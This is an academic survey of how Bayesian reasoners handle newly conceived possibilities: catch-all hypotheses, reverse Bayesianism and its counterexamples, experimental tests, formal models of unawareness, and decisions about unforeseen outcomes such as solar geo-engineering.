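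Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, mentioned and quickly dismissed the shortcut of giving the catch-all the average likelihood of the stated hypotheses. In the inspector's case that average is 0.00016, while contaminated strips give the evidence a probability of 1, which is over 6,000 times as high. People look for a new hypothesis when the old ones fit badly, so the average will tend to be far too low in the cases where the catch-all matters.

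De Canson thinks the critics are too quick to conclude that we know nothing about the catch-all just because we don't know what it contains. Her example is a wrapped book that might be a novel or a collection of poems. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think it is neither, although she can't say what else it might be. Similarly, a physicist who has read about how past theories failed may be confident that nobody has thought of the true theory yet.

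De Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to weigh. Someone with no training in physics who is told that the candidates are supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands neither any better than "something else". The recipient of the book may have no idea whether a novel is more likely than poems, but still be fairly sure that it is neither. She therefore holds that the catch-all is sometimes harder to weigh than other hypotheses and sometimes easier, and that this is no reason to ban it.

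Her examples show that people can sometimes give the catch-all a sensible credence. They are less convincing about whether people can judge how likely detailed evidence would be if the catch-all were true. The inspector might know from her colleagues that when five tests out of five come up positive, the cause is usually something nobody had listed. That would be enough, but the first person to see a strange result has no such record of similar cases.

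### Too little probability for new theories, or too much?

Earman's worry that the catch-all will shrink as new theories are taken out of it does not apply if nobody has specified its prior probability, τ. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest imagining τ as a number extremely close to 1, so that plenty of probability is left however many theories are removed. A person who is practically certain that her list is complete can instead make τ tiny. Suppose that τ is one in a million, and that under the catch-all every test would be positive. After five positives the catch-all has a probability of about 0.6%, and after ten it has 95%. Even with a very small τ, the catch-all can therefore become probable if the stated hypotheses fit the data badly.

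The inspector's case also answers his other doubt, about revolutions. The probability of a dirty kitchen fell from near certainty to 0.0003 when a better explanation was added, so older hypotheses can become much less probable. These probabilities are conditional on the list of hypotheses. The unconditional probabilities don't change when the list grows, but nobody knows what they are.

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, found the opposite danger, that new hypotheses get too much probability. If an ordinary Bayesian gives the true hypothesis a prior above zero, her predictions will, with probability 1, converge to the true probabilities. If her list of hypotheses eventually stops growing, a Bayesian with a catch-all has the same guarantee from the moment the true hypothesis joins the list. She has no such guarantee if new hypotheses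 may keep arriving forever.

In their counterexample, a gambler gives a prior of 3/4 to the true hypothesis, that a coin is fair, and the remaining 1/4 to the catch-all. After 20 tosses, a friend proposes that the coin was bound to land exactly as it did, and that the next toss will be heads with probability 0.9. The true hypothesis gives those 20 results a probability of about one in a million, while the friend's gives them a probability of 1. Even with a prior of only 1/8, the friend's hypothesis now has nearly all the probability, so the gambler expects heads.

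The next toss may come out tails, and either way the friend's hypothesis treats later tosses as fair. But after a while the friend comes back with another hypothesis fitted to the record in the same way. If each new hypothesis takes half of the remaining reserve, the priors keep halving. This doesn't protect the gambler, because each extra toss also roughly halves the probability that the existing hypotheses give to the record, so waiting one toss longer each time is enough to make up for the smaller prior. For the tenth hypothesis, a stretch of 13 tosses after the ninth is enough to give it at least two thirds of the probability. The gambler's predictions therefore keep going wrong forever, although the true hypothesis has been on her list all along.

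The failure is simpler in the silent version, because nothing stops her from giving every new hypothesis a large probability directly. The vocal version sets no limit either, because it leaves τ unspecified.

A sensible gambler would stop listening to this friend. Sterkenburg and de Heide agree that scientists normally look for new hypotheses only when the old ones fit badly, but they wanted a guarantee that does not rely on this. Wenmackers and Romeijn's rules also allow the prior of 1/8, although a much lower one would be better. There are about a million possible records of 20 tosses, so a hypothesis that picks out one of them after the fact deserves a prior of about a millionth.

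The repair has two parts. First, the gambler sets aside a reserve of definite size, from which all new hypotheses must take their priors. Second, when someone proposes a new hypothesis, she treats it as if it had given the past tosses the same probability she gave them herself (the product of all her past predictions), however well it actually fits them. The new hypothesis then starts with a posterior equal to its prior and gains only by predicting later tosses better than she does, so the friend's trick stops working. Sterkenburg and de Heide call this reasoner *forward-looking*, and prove that once the truth is on her list, her prediction of the next observation converges on the true probability. They suspect that the same holds for predictions about the distant future, but have not proved it.

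The drawback is that old evidence no longer counts for new hypotheses. In the restaurant example, the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated would get the same likelihood for the five positives as the inspector's earlier prediction, 0.00016. Its probability would therefore stay at 1/3, and a dirty kitchen would have the other 2/3. She would have to order five more dishes, and see five more positives, to become 99.9% sure of the contamination. Wenmackers and Romeijn devised the example to explain why she doesn't need to order any more. Under the forward-looking rule, Mercury's orbit would likewise not count as evidence for general relativity.

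Sterkenburg and de Heide see this as a merit, because a person who invents a hypothesis to fit some data and then counts the data in its favour may be counting them twice. That is right about the friend with the coin, but it seems wrong about the hypothesis about the strips. Anyone might have thought of that hypothesis before the tests, and it would have made the same prediction. The rule treats the two cases alike because the only fact it uses about a hypothesis is when it was added to the list.

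### Must everyone include "none of the above"?

De Canson makes the more ambitious claim that a Bayesian never needed to add a catch-all, because it was there from the start. On the orthodox view she defends, the set of possibilities includes everything that could be true as a matter of, say, logic, and it doesn't grow when a person has a new idea. A probability function that covers a claim must also cover its negation. So someone with a credence in "a novel or poems" also has one in "neither", and when they hear of short stories, they split "neither" into "short stories" and "something else still".

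Most writers on the subject treat the catch-all as a special device to prepare for future discoveries, but de Canson argues that it is an ordinary negation. It negates the hypotheses already stated just as "it won't rain" negates "it will rain", and nobody notices a difference if the forecaster says "dry" instead. Only the logical relations between propositions matter in the mathematics, so nothing there distinguishes a catch-all from any other proposition. Her argument shows that orthodox Bayesians can describe awareness growth without changing their theory. Those who define the possibilities as whatever a person has in mind, as Steele and Stefánsson do, can accept the mathematics and reject her starting point.

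In earlier work (2020), she also argued that nobody should be certain of something that only observation can settle and that their evidence hasn't settled. The householder's evidence doesn't show that it was the cat or the wind, so by this rule the householder should keep some credence for "neither". Romanovskiy answers that the householder has only assumed for now that it was one or the other, without settling the question. She can drop the assumption later, just as someone can finish a series of experiments and still reopen the matter when a new idea comes up.

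Strevens also gave an argument based on betting. If a person's credences in her listed hypotheses add up to 1, she should be willing to risk everything she owns, for next to nothing, on the truth being among them. Romanovskiy agrees that she should refuse, but says that the offer itself brings "none of them" to her attention, so she can then give it some credence and turn the bet down. The argument shows that she should include the catch-all when somebody raises it, not that she was wrong to leave it out before. People often deliberate without a "none of the above", and Romanovskiy sees nothing irrational in that.

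But someone can exploit the gap with a bet that doesn't mention it. The neighbour sells the householder tickets on the cat and the wind, and the householder has already paid by the time she thinks of a third possibility.

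## How should beliefs change when a new possibility comes to mind?

When the householder thinks of the raccoon, she has already given all her credence to the cat (0.6) and the wind (0.4), so any credence she gives the raccoon must come from them. Suppose she decides to give it 0.2. She could take all of it from the wind, take 0.1 from each, or divide the loss some other way. Her credences add up to 1 in every case, so the laws of probability give her no reason to prefer one.

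The best-known answer is *reverse Bayesianism*, a rule that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. It requires her to keep the ratios between her old credences. The cat was one and a half times as probable as the wind and should stay so, which means multiplying both credences by 0.8. In symbols, if P is her credence before the new possibility occurs to her and P⁺ her credence afterwards, then

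P⁺(A) ÷ P⁺(B) = P(A) ÷ P(B)

for any two mutually exclusive hypotheses A and B that she already had in mind and gave some credence. Ordinary learning shrinks a person's set of possibilities. Here the set grows, hence "reverse".

| Hypothesis | Before | Raccoon at 0.2 | Raccoon at 0.5 | After she rules out the raccoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Wind | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
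| Raccoon | Not on the list | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cat to wind | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |

The rule leaves the raccoon's own credence open, so she still has to settle that by judgement.

### From choices to ratios

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on a person's choices. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, illustrate their model with a drug company choosing between two research programmes. At first the managers think that each programme will either yield a treatment for a certain disease or fail. A state of the world specifies the result of both programmes, so there are four states. If the managers realise that either programme might instead yield a treatment for some other disease, there are nine states, including the original four.

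The usual axioms of decision theory ensure that the managers choose as if they were maximising expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Karni and Vierø add two assumptions about what happens when the managers' awareness grows: their attitude to risk stays the same, and so do their preferences among options when these are compared only over the old states. Together, these assumptions imply that the ratios between the probabilities of the old states also stay the same.

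With credences of 0.6 in the cat and 0.4 in the wind, the householder is indifferent between a ticket that pays $40 if it was the cat and one that pays $60 if it was the wind, because each is worth $24 to her. Neither ticket pays anything if it was the raccoon, so thinking of the raccoon gives her no reason to prefer one of them. If she stays indifferent, then 40 × P⁺(cat) = 60 × P⁺(wind), and the cat is still one and a half times as probable as the wind. The condition on attitudes to risk rules out the possibility that her preferences stay the same because a change in how she values money offsets a change in that ratio.

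The philosopher Richard Bradley adopted the rule in a 2017 book and applied it more widely. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, explains his version using Bradley's own example of tomorrow's weather. Someone gives a credence of 0.4 to "rainy and cold" and 0.1 to "snowy and cold". If it occurs to her that the day might be misty instead, she should still consider "rainy and cold" four times as probable as "snowy and cold". If she starts to distinguish humid days from dry ones, she has only refined her possibilities, so a credence of 0.2 in "cloudy and cold" should remain 0.2, divided somehow between humid and dry. Bradley argues that finding one's categories too coarse "does not give one any reason to change one's attitude" to them.

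Wenmackers and Romeijn's method also obeys the rule, which is why considering the possibility of contaminated strips did not change the inspector's odds of a dirty kitchen over a clean one. Shaving off probability from a catch-all for a new hypothesis obeys it trivially, since the old hypotheses keep the same credences.

### The case for keeping the ratios

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, trace the rule's appeal to a maxim behind conditionalisation, that one should leave alone any credence the learning experience doesn't directly affect. They divide conditionalisation into two parts, in which a person becomes certain of what she has learned and her credences conditional on it stay as they were. Reverse Bayesianism is a counterpart to the second. If the householder supposes that it was either the cat or the wind, she should have the same credences as before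 she thought of the raccoon.

The last column of the table shows the benefit of this approach. If she finds out that the raccoon was asleep in a shed all night, conditionalisation returns her to 0.6 for the cat and 0.4 for the wind. If she had taken the raccoon's 0.2 entirely from the wind, she would have ended with 0.75 for the cat and 0.25 for the wind. Merely considering and rejecting a raccoon would have made her more confident that it was the cat, which seems absurd. But this argument relies on the raccoon having no bearing on the choice between cat and wind, and some new possibilities do affect the choice between the old ones.

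### A surprise party

Steele and Stefánsson imagine that your partner said she would be working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair, rather than being just warm friends or acquaintances. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning your birthday party. You had not thought of that, and now an affair seems much less likely compared with a warm friendship.

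To see what happens to the ratios, suppose that we give the party a credence of 0.5 and that only warm friends would plan one together.

| Hypothesis | Before | Afterwards, no party | Afterwards, party | Afterwards, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affair | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Warm friends | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Acquaintances | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

Before the new possibility came to mind, an affair was eight times as probable as a warm friendship. It is now less probable than the friendship, and the change is not irrational. Steele and Stefánsson find the same pattern among physicists, who, once they had heard of special relativity, revised their relative confidence in older hypotheses about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion.

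The rule assumes that a new possibility excludes the old ones, and in the example it does not. If a raccoon made the noise, then neither the cat nor the wind did, but planning a party is a way of being warm friends. In Karni and Vierø's model the assumption always holds for an expansion, because each state is a complete description and so a new state is incompatible with every old one. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be right in that limited setting, but they argue against it as a general requirement of rationality.

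A defender of the rule can reply that "warm friends" used to mean "warm friends who met for one of the reasons I had thought of", and that the ratio between this narrower hypothesis and an affair is still eight to one, as the table's column without a party shows. Steele and Stefánsson call this reply ad hoc, since a person who wonders whether her partner is having an affair is surely asking the same question before and after she thinks of a new possibility. Mahtani adds that if the old hypotheses turn into new ones whenever awareness grows, the rule no longer applies to anything.

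### A film in an unknown language

The second counterexample concerns refinement. You know that the local cinema will show a thriller or a comedy tonight, in French or German. It then occurs to you that the language might be easy or difficult, which matters because your French and German are poor. You think the owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller.

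Suppose you began by giving each genre a probability of 0.5. You now think there is a 90% chance that the language is easy, and that 70% of easy films and 30% of difficult ones are thrillers. The probability of a thriller is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, but Bradley's version of the rule requires it to stay at 0.5.

This example challenges the assumption that splitting old possibilities into finer ones doesn't change the probabilities of the old ones. Once you distinguish easy from difficult language, you can use something you already knew, the owner's character, as evidence about the genre. Similarly, once the inspector thought of contaminated strips, her existing test results took on a new meaning.

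One objection is that this only corrects sloppy reasoning, since you could have inferred from the owner's character that the film would be undemanding. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you had most of what you needed for the inference but could not have made it, because you had never considered that a film's language can make it demanding.

### Weaker rules

In the party example, your credences given that there is no party are still 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A natural fallback is therefore to keep only what Steele and Stefánsson call *Awareness Rigidity*. This requires that a person's new credence in any old hypothesis, given that one of the old possibilities is true, equal her old credence in it.

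This weaker rule fits the party but not the film. Dividing films into easy and difficult adds nothing outside the old possibilities, so T is certain and the rule requires you to keep every old credence unchanged. You would again have to give 0.5 to a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject Awareness Rigidity as a general rule. They leave open whether it holds for expansions, but suspect that it could fail there too if the new idea is disruptive enough. In their model, a possibility is a list of which simple claims are true and which are false, so becoming aware of one new claim changes every possibility a person has. They conclude that she has no clear way to tell which credences a new idea affects.

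*Beyond Uncertainty* also keeps a restricted form of reverse Bayesianism, which applies to two hypotheses only if the growth in awareness is "evidentially irrelevant" to the comparison between them. Mahtani explains that this means the new possibility either excludes both hypotheses or, supposing it is true, leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. The raccoon possibility excludes both hypotheses, so the householder should keep her ratio of 3 to 2. The party possibility meets neither condition, so the rule doesn't apply.

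The restriction removes the counterexamples, but in some cases it leaves a rule that rules nothing out. In the film example, one of the new claims, easy or difficult, must be true, so supposing that one of them is true changes nothing. The second test is then passed only if the ratio has stayed the same. The restricted rule requires you to keep a ratio only when this test is passed, so you can change the ratio in such refinements without breaking the rule.

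### The other tenant and the other tails

Mahtani found a pair of cases that are a problem even for the restricted rule. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear singing from the shower. You assign probability 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob, the only tenant you know of. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

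Unrestricted reverse Bayesianism prevents you from giving this idea any credence. The landlord and "a tenant" had equal credences, and they cover every case, so each must stay at 0.5. The landlord and Bob also had equal credences, so Bob must stay at 0.5 as well, which leaves nothing for the other tenant. The restricted rule avoids this problem. The new possibility excludes both the landlord and Bob, so only the ratio of their credences has to stay the same, and you could give 0.4 to each and 0.2 to the other tenant.

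In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, and then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Stonehenge excludes both heads and the lion, so the restricted rule requires these two to stay equally probable. If you give Stonehenge a probability of 0.2, the probability of heads must fall from 0.5 to 0.4, even though you know the coin is fair.

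| | The singer | The coin |
|---|---|---|
| Credences before | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 |
| New possibility, at 0.2 | Another tenant | Stonehenge |
| Sensible credences afterwards | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3 |
| Ratio that stays at 1 to 1 | Landlord to Bob | Heads to tails |
| Ratio that changes | Landlord to "a tenant" | Heads to lion |

The two cases have the same formal structure and the same initial credences but call for opposite responses. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction can repair the rule. She argues against the assumption that a person's credences in the possibilities they have in mind are enough to determine which ratios they should keep.

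Mahtani proposes that people also have attitudes towards possibilities they are not conscious of. Suppose you hear someone singing in the shower at Bob's flat. You run the kitchen tap, and the singer shouts that he is a tenant too. You will be mildly surprised if you have never visited before and the flat looks like communal accommodation, but astonished if you often stay there and thought you knew everyone who lived in it. The other tenant had not crossed your mind in either case, so on Bradley's view you had no attitude towards him, which leaves the difference in surprise unexplained. Mahtani thinks you were already disposed to find him more likely in the first case than in the second. That disposition may count as a credence, and if it does, your beliefs can change by conditionalisation. For example, an odd tone in the singing might both bring another tenant to mind and make one more probable.

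This is plausible for the householder who sees raccoons on the bins every week. Mahtani sets aside cases that involve radically new concepts, so her proposal helps little with a theory like general relativity. She admits that it doesn't explain why credences sometimes shift when a possibility simply comes to mind. But she regards this as part of a wider problem, because a philosopher can also change her mind by noticing how three familiar claims are connected.

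We may be able to explain the coin example without unconscious attitudes. You are fully aware that the coin is fair, so your probability for heads stays at 0.5 however many designs there are for tails. You have no comparable knowledge that tenants as a group sing as often as landlords. A theory that represented this difference could treat the two cases differently, but it would need more information than reverse Bayesianism uses.

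### Two stages, or a new prior

Some defenders keep the rule by dividing each episode into two steps. In the film example, you first notice that the language could be easy or difficult and keep the probability of a thriller at 0.5. You then remember the owner's character and raise it to 0.66. Joe Roussos, a philosopher who defends reverse Bayesianism, likewise separates awareness revision from belief extension. On this view, changing the set of possibilities and deciding how probable the new ones are are separate tasks that need not follow the same rule.

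Steele and Stefánsson reject the general strategy. They regard the second stage as an odd, spontaneous learning event, since you learn nothing between the first stage and the second. They may underestimate how long it takes a person to work out what a new idea implies. Someone could easily think of the difficulty of the language on the way to the cinema and of the owner only at the door. A bigger problem with the strategy is that almost any change in the ratios can be assigned to the second stage, so it is hard to say what would count against the rule.

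Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, asks why anyone should trust their old probability ratios after discovering that the list of possibilities behind them was incomplete. In his proposal, a person has several candidate priors, with some degree of confidence in each, and uses the one she trusts most. A new possibility can lead her to switch to another prior.

Here is his example applied to the cinema. You are 90% confident that thrillers and comedies are equally probable, and 10% confident that a thriller is twice as probable as a comedy. You use the prior you trust most, which is the first. Then you think of the distinction between easy and difficult language, and each prior has to be extended to cover it. You see ten ways of extending the first prior, so its 90% divides into ten shares of 9%. You see only one way of extending the second, which keeps its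 full 10%. You now trust the second prior most, so your odds of a thriller against a comedy change from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1. To someone watching, you have broken reverse Bayesianism, although you applied it to every prior and to your confidence in them. The same thing can happen if you begin 99% confident in the first prior and see a hundred ways of extending it.

The switch depends on using only the most trusted prior. If you averaged the two priors, weighted by confidence, the probability of a thriller would be about 0.517 both before and after, and the ratio would not change. The switch also depends on how many ways of extending each prior you distinguish, which seems a poor reason to change a belief about thrillers. The proposal makes more sense for ideas that overturn a person's whole view of a subject, which Schipper calls transformative. He still expects the ordinary rule to be useful,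 since economists can use it to derive results about contracts between people who are aware of different things.

### Do people keep the ratios?

Becker and colleagues tested the rule with real urns and 344 students in Germany. The students watched 20 draws, with replacement, from an urn that contained 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. They did not know these numbers, and estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters then brought out a hidden second urn, drew a ball with a new value of 15 or 375 tokens, and emptied all 15 of its balls into the first urn. The students gave new estimates, and accurate estimates improved their pay. The experimenters had told two of the four groups that the first urn held only two prizes, and had warned the other two that new balls might be added.

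The true proportions of the old prizes fell from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.32 and 0.48, which happen to match the householder's credences. The groups' average estimates fell by 0.08 to 0.10 for the less common prize and by 0.11 to 0.14 for the more common one, close to the correct 0.08 and 0.12. The ratio between the two estimates changed by at most 0.04 on average in any group. In a Bayesian test, the data were 7 to 16 times as probable if the average ratio had stayed the same as if it had changed.

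Reverse Bayesianism describes the students' average better than it describes the typical student. In counts that Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023) presented in a talk also called *Reverse Bayesianism*, 68 of 343 students kept exactly the same ratio. Most of the others changed it slightly. In three of the four groups, about as many students raised it as lowered it. In the fourth, whose members had been warned of new balls and then saw a high prize, 61 changed it one way and 29 the other.

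In a second experiment, 174 students in Britain each drew 30 marbles, with replacement, from each of four virtual urns. After every draw they estimated the share of each colour they had seen and the share of all other colours together. When a third or fourth colour turned up, the ratios between the earlier colours showed no reliable change, though the evidence was weaker than in the first experiment. For the third colour, students kept the ratio exactly on 193 of 427 occasions, but on 116 of these they had left their estimates of the old colours unchanged. Shaving off from a catch-all requires such unchanged estimates, but a button for re-entering the previous answers may also have encouraged them. On average, students gave the new colour and the remaining unseen colours together a larger share than they had given the unseen colours before, which shaving off does not allow.

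Both experiments tested the rule in cases where even its critics accept it. The new prize or colour and the old ones were mutually exclusive, and the new one had no bearing on the relative numbers of the old ones. In the first experiment, the students also saw the urn's contents change, whereas the householder's raccoon had been a possibility all along.

A student who didn't think about the old ratio would also leave it unchanged. Becker (2023), in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, registered a follow-up to separate the two explanations. 241 people drew 40 marbles from each of three virtual urns, and were told that the mixture might change after the 30th draw from the first urn, the 20th from the second and the 10th from the third. Half were also told that any new mixture would consist of five equally common colours. A thoughtful participant should then rely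 less on the old ratios as surprising colours turn up, because the old draws may no longer describe the urn.

*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that people broadly keep the ratios when the new world contains elements of the old one. When a change of regime is possible, they eventually abandon their old model for a completely different one. This looks more like Schipper's reasoner than a strict follower of the rule. However, the participants had been told of a reason to distrust their earlier estimates, while someone who merely thinks of a new possibility has not.

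## Can someone plan for possibilities they cannot name?

Reverse Bayesianism applies only after the householder has thought of the raccoon. Before then, she may still suspect that she has overlooked something, and may go downstairs to look. A theory of planning for such cases has to represent someone who is unaware of a possibility, and then someone who suspects that she is unaware of some. Even the first is hard, because the usual model of knowledge cannot represent unawareness.

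### A proof that nobody is unaware of anything

Economists and logicians usually model knowledge with a set of *states*, each a complete description of how things might be. In each state, a person considers certain states possible, and she knows a claim if it is true in all of them. The householder in the dark cannot tell whether she is in the state where the cat made the noise or the one where the wind did. She knows there was a noise, because that is true in both states, but she does not know that the cat made it.

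In the standard version, the states fall into separate groups, and a person cannot tell the states within a group apart. Anyone who doesn't know a claim then knows that she doesn't know it, because she is equally ignorant in every state of the group. This describes someone who is unsure, but not someone who is unaware. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a man who is having a house built and has never thought that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know that they forbid it, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. (The economist Oliver Hart made this oversight with his own house.)

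Some theorists therefore let the groups overlap. In an example based on Sherlock Holmes, the dog barks at any human intruder and the cat howls at any canine one. One night both are silent, and Holmes infers that nobody came. Watson would understand a bark or a howl, but he infers nothing from silence, so he still considers all three states possible. He doesn't know that there was a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, since he hasn't ruled out the state in which the dog barks and he does know. He therefore seems unaware of the possibility. But if unawareness means not knowing, not knowing that one doesn't know, and so on at every level, the model implies that Watson is unaware of a human intruder yet aware of his own unawareness of one, which is absurd.

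Dekel and colleagues proved that no adjustment of the groups will help. They assumed the following about any claim E:

- Someone who is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- Nobody ever knows that she is unaware of E in particular.
- Someone who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.
- Everyone knows the trivial truths, meaning those that hold in every state.

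Suppose that the householder is unaware of raccoons. Then she is also unaware of this unawareness, and so she doesn't know that she doesn't know about it. But nobody in any state knows such a thing about herself. "She doesn't know that she is unaware of raccoons" is therefore true in every state, which makes it a trivial truth, and she must know it. This is a contradiction, so she cannot be unaware of raccoons or of anything else. In symbols, K(E) is the set of states in which she knows E, U(E) the set in which she is unaware of it, Ω the set of all states, and ¬ picks out all the other states:

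U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

The problem remains if we weaken the assumption about trivial truths. Suppose people know only the trivial truths about things they have thought of, so that someone who has thought of raccoons knows that if it was a raccoon, it was a raccoon. Dekel and colleagues show that anyone who is unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything and knows nothing. Replacing knowledge with degrees of belief doesn't help either. Schipper (2014) notes in *Awareness* that a person with probabilities always gives the whole set of states a probability of 1, so she believes the trivial truths to any degree required.

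The problem arises because the model represents a claim only by the states in which it is true. "It was the cat or it wasn't" and "it was a raccoon or it wasn't" are both true in every state, so the model treats them as the same claim. In the model, anyone who knows the first must also know the second, even if she has never thought of raccoons.

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the proof needs its assumptions to hold in every state of the model, including states that are there only to describe what a person fails to rule out. To represent someone who doesn't know that she doesn't know of her unawareness, a theorist would normally include a state in which she does know of it. That state violates the assumption that nobody can know of their own unawareness, but this isn't a problem if the state isn't meant to describe a situation that could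 arise. If the assumptions only have to hold in states that could arise, unawareness is possible, as Fritz and Lederman prove with a three-state model.

They then found a different obstacle. Suppose that anyone who is aware of a denial is aware of what it denies, and that anyone who is aware of "A and B" is aware of A and of B. The householder has thought of the cat. "It was the cat" is true in the same states as "it was the cat, and it's false that it both was and wasn't a raccoon", so the model counts her as aware of the longer claim too. By the two assumptions, she is then aware of raccoons, even if she has never thought of them. This argument works within a single state. Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending to something, having the concepts for it and being able to process it, and suggest that in two of these senses a person can be aware of a combination without being aware of its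 parts.

### Two ways round the proof

In 1988 the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had already proposed a model that the proof does not cover. For each state, the model lists the sentences that a person is aware of. She *implicitly* knows whatever is true in all the states she considers possible, and *explicitly* knows only the truths among these that are on her list. The householder implicitly knows that it was a raccoon or it wasn't, but because "raccoon" isn't on her list, she doesn't explicitly know it. In this model, two sentences can be true in the same states while she is aware of only one.

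The list can contain anything, so it can represent many kinds of limited attention. Someone might be aware of search results in one order but not in another because she stops reading after the first good one. Schipper objects to implicit knowledge, which he compares to Isaac Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity without being aware of it. The model is also written from an outsider's point of view, so if the householder saw the model of her own mind, she would find the word "raccoon" in it.

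In *Interactive Unawareness* (2004), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper replaced the single set of states with several, ordered from richer to poorer vocabularies. Schipper illustrates this with a firm worth $100 a share. The owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would cut the value by $20, and a potential buyer knows of a possible innovation that would add $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility. The model has four sets of states, one mentioning both possibilities, one only the lawsuit, one only the innovation, and one neither. The true state belongs to the richest set, but the owner considers only states that mention the lawsuit, and the buyer only states that mention the innovation. The owner knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, and the buyer knows that the owner is unaware of the innovation. The owner therefore thinks the buyer considers only states that mention neither.

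In the buyer's states, "there will be a lawsuit" is neither true nor false. The proof relied on "she doesn't know that she is unaware of the lawsuit" being true in every state, which meant she had to know it. That statement is now true only in states whose vocabulary includes the lawsuit, so she need not know it and the proof fails.

In this model, a person is aware of a claim exactly when she knows it or knows that she doesn't know it. This definition is right only if she never holds false beliefs. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) gives the counterexample of an overconfident investor who wrongly believes that a firm is profitable. He doesn't know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he thinks he does. The definition therefore counts him as unaware of the claim, even though he believes it.

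### A medicine with unknown effects

A person can also suspect that her vocabulary is incomplete. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, describe a logic in which she can know that there are facts she is unaware of, without knowing which. In their earlier version, she couldn't be unsure whether there were any. The 2009 version allows this by letting the language differ from one possible world to another.

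Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add probabilities and values, so that the suspicion can affect what a person does. They give the example of an old and a new medicine for the same illness. Each can succeed, fail, or have a consequence that nobody can yet describe, such as a side effect that takes years to appear. They call this third outcome x, or "none of the above". A state specifies what each medicine would do, so there are nine states, five of which involve x.

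If a patient's preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways, she chooses as though she had a credence in each state and a value for each consequence, including the unknown consequence x. A high value for x represents excitement about the unknown, and a low one represents fear. Suppose success is worth 1 to her, failure 0 and x some value u. She gives the old medicine a 0.6 chance of success and no chance of x, so it is worth 0.6. She gives the new one a 0.7 chance of success, a 0.2 chance of failure and a 0.1 chance of x, so it is worth 0.7 + 0.1u. She will take the old medicine if u is below −1, which means she thinks the drop from failure to x is larger than the drop from success to failure.

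An observer could detect her suspicion because she would rather bet on the new medicine succeeding than on the old one, yet she takes the old one. If she considered only success and failure, she would take the medicine she would rather bet on.

Karni and Vierø only use gambles that somebody could settle. A promise of "whatever turns up" can be kept only if something new is discovered, so they allow gambles to yield x, the undiscovered consequence, only in the five states that involve it.

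This explains what it could mean to value something indescribable, but it doesn't tell the patient what value to choose. The model also gives x the same value whichever medicine produces it, although she might reasonably fear a surprise from an experimental drug more than one from aspirin. Karni and Vierø contrast their theory with one by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, in which an unforeseen consequence is either better than every known one or worse than every known one. Under that theory, anyone who thought that only the new medicine could bring a bad surprise would have to refuse it, however good its known results.

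### Solar radiation management

Steele and Stefánsson consider a decision with much higher stakes, about *solar radiation management* (also called solar geo-engineering), which could involve putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions do something similar, but nobody has tried it on the scale needed to combat climate change, and the side effects are mostly unknown. A policy-maker might expect refinement, such as learning to describe severe smog in more detail, or expansion, such as discovering an effect incompatible with everything on her list of possible effects.

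To allow for expansion, Steele and Stefánsson add a "subjective catch-all" to her list of outcomes. It stands for whatever she suspects she may later be able to describe, not for everything she has overlooked. Suppose she gives the outcomes she can describe a total probability of 0.9 and the catch-all 0.1, and that going ahead is on average 10 units better than holding back across the outcomes she can describe. She should hold back if she expects going ahead to be more than 90 units worse in the catch-all, because 0.1 × 90 equals 0.9 × 10. Someone who thinks the scheme is good in every respect she can name can therefore reject it and still maximise expected value. However, she has to consider possible surprises under both options, since continued warming may bring some too.

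Some philosophers doubt that the policy-maker can put a value on the catch-all. Laurie Paul thinks that when people face an experience that would change them, they can only consider the value of making a discovery. Karni and Vierø similarly interpret the value of x as an attitude to surprise. That may suit a visitor to an arts festival who hopes to find new artists, but the policy-maker cannot use her taste for surprises to judge what the particles will do to other people's harvests.

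Steele and Stefánsson think that the policy-maker can weigh the catch-all much as she weighs other vague possibilities. A cyclist deciding whether to drive to work can consider "some unusual road incident" without specifying whether it would be a collision or swooping magpies. The comparison is good up to a point, but the cyclist knows that most road incidents are worse for people on bicycles. The policy-maker knows much less about "some unforeseen effect in the stratosphere", so she has to rely on what happened with other technologies.

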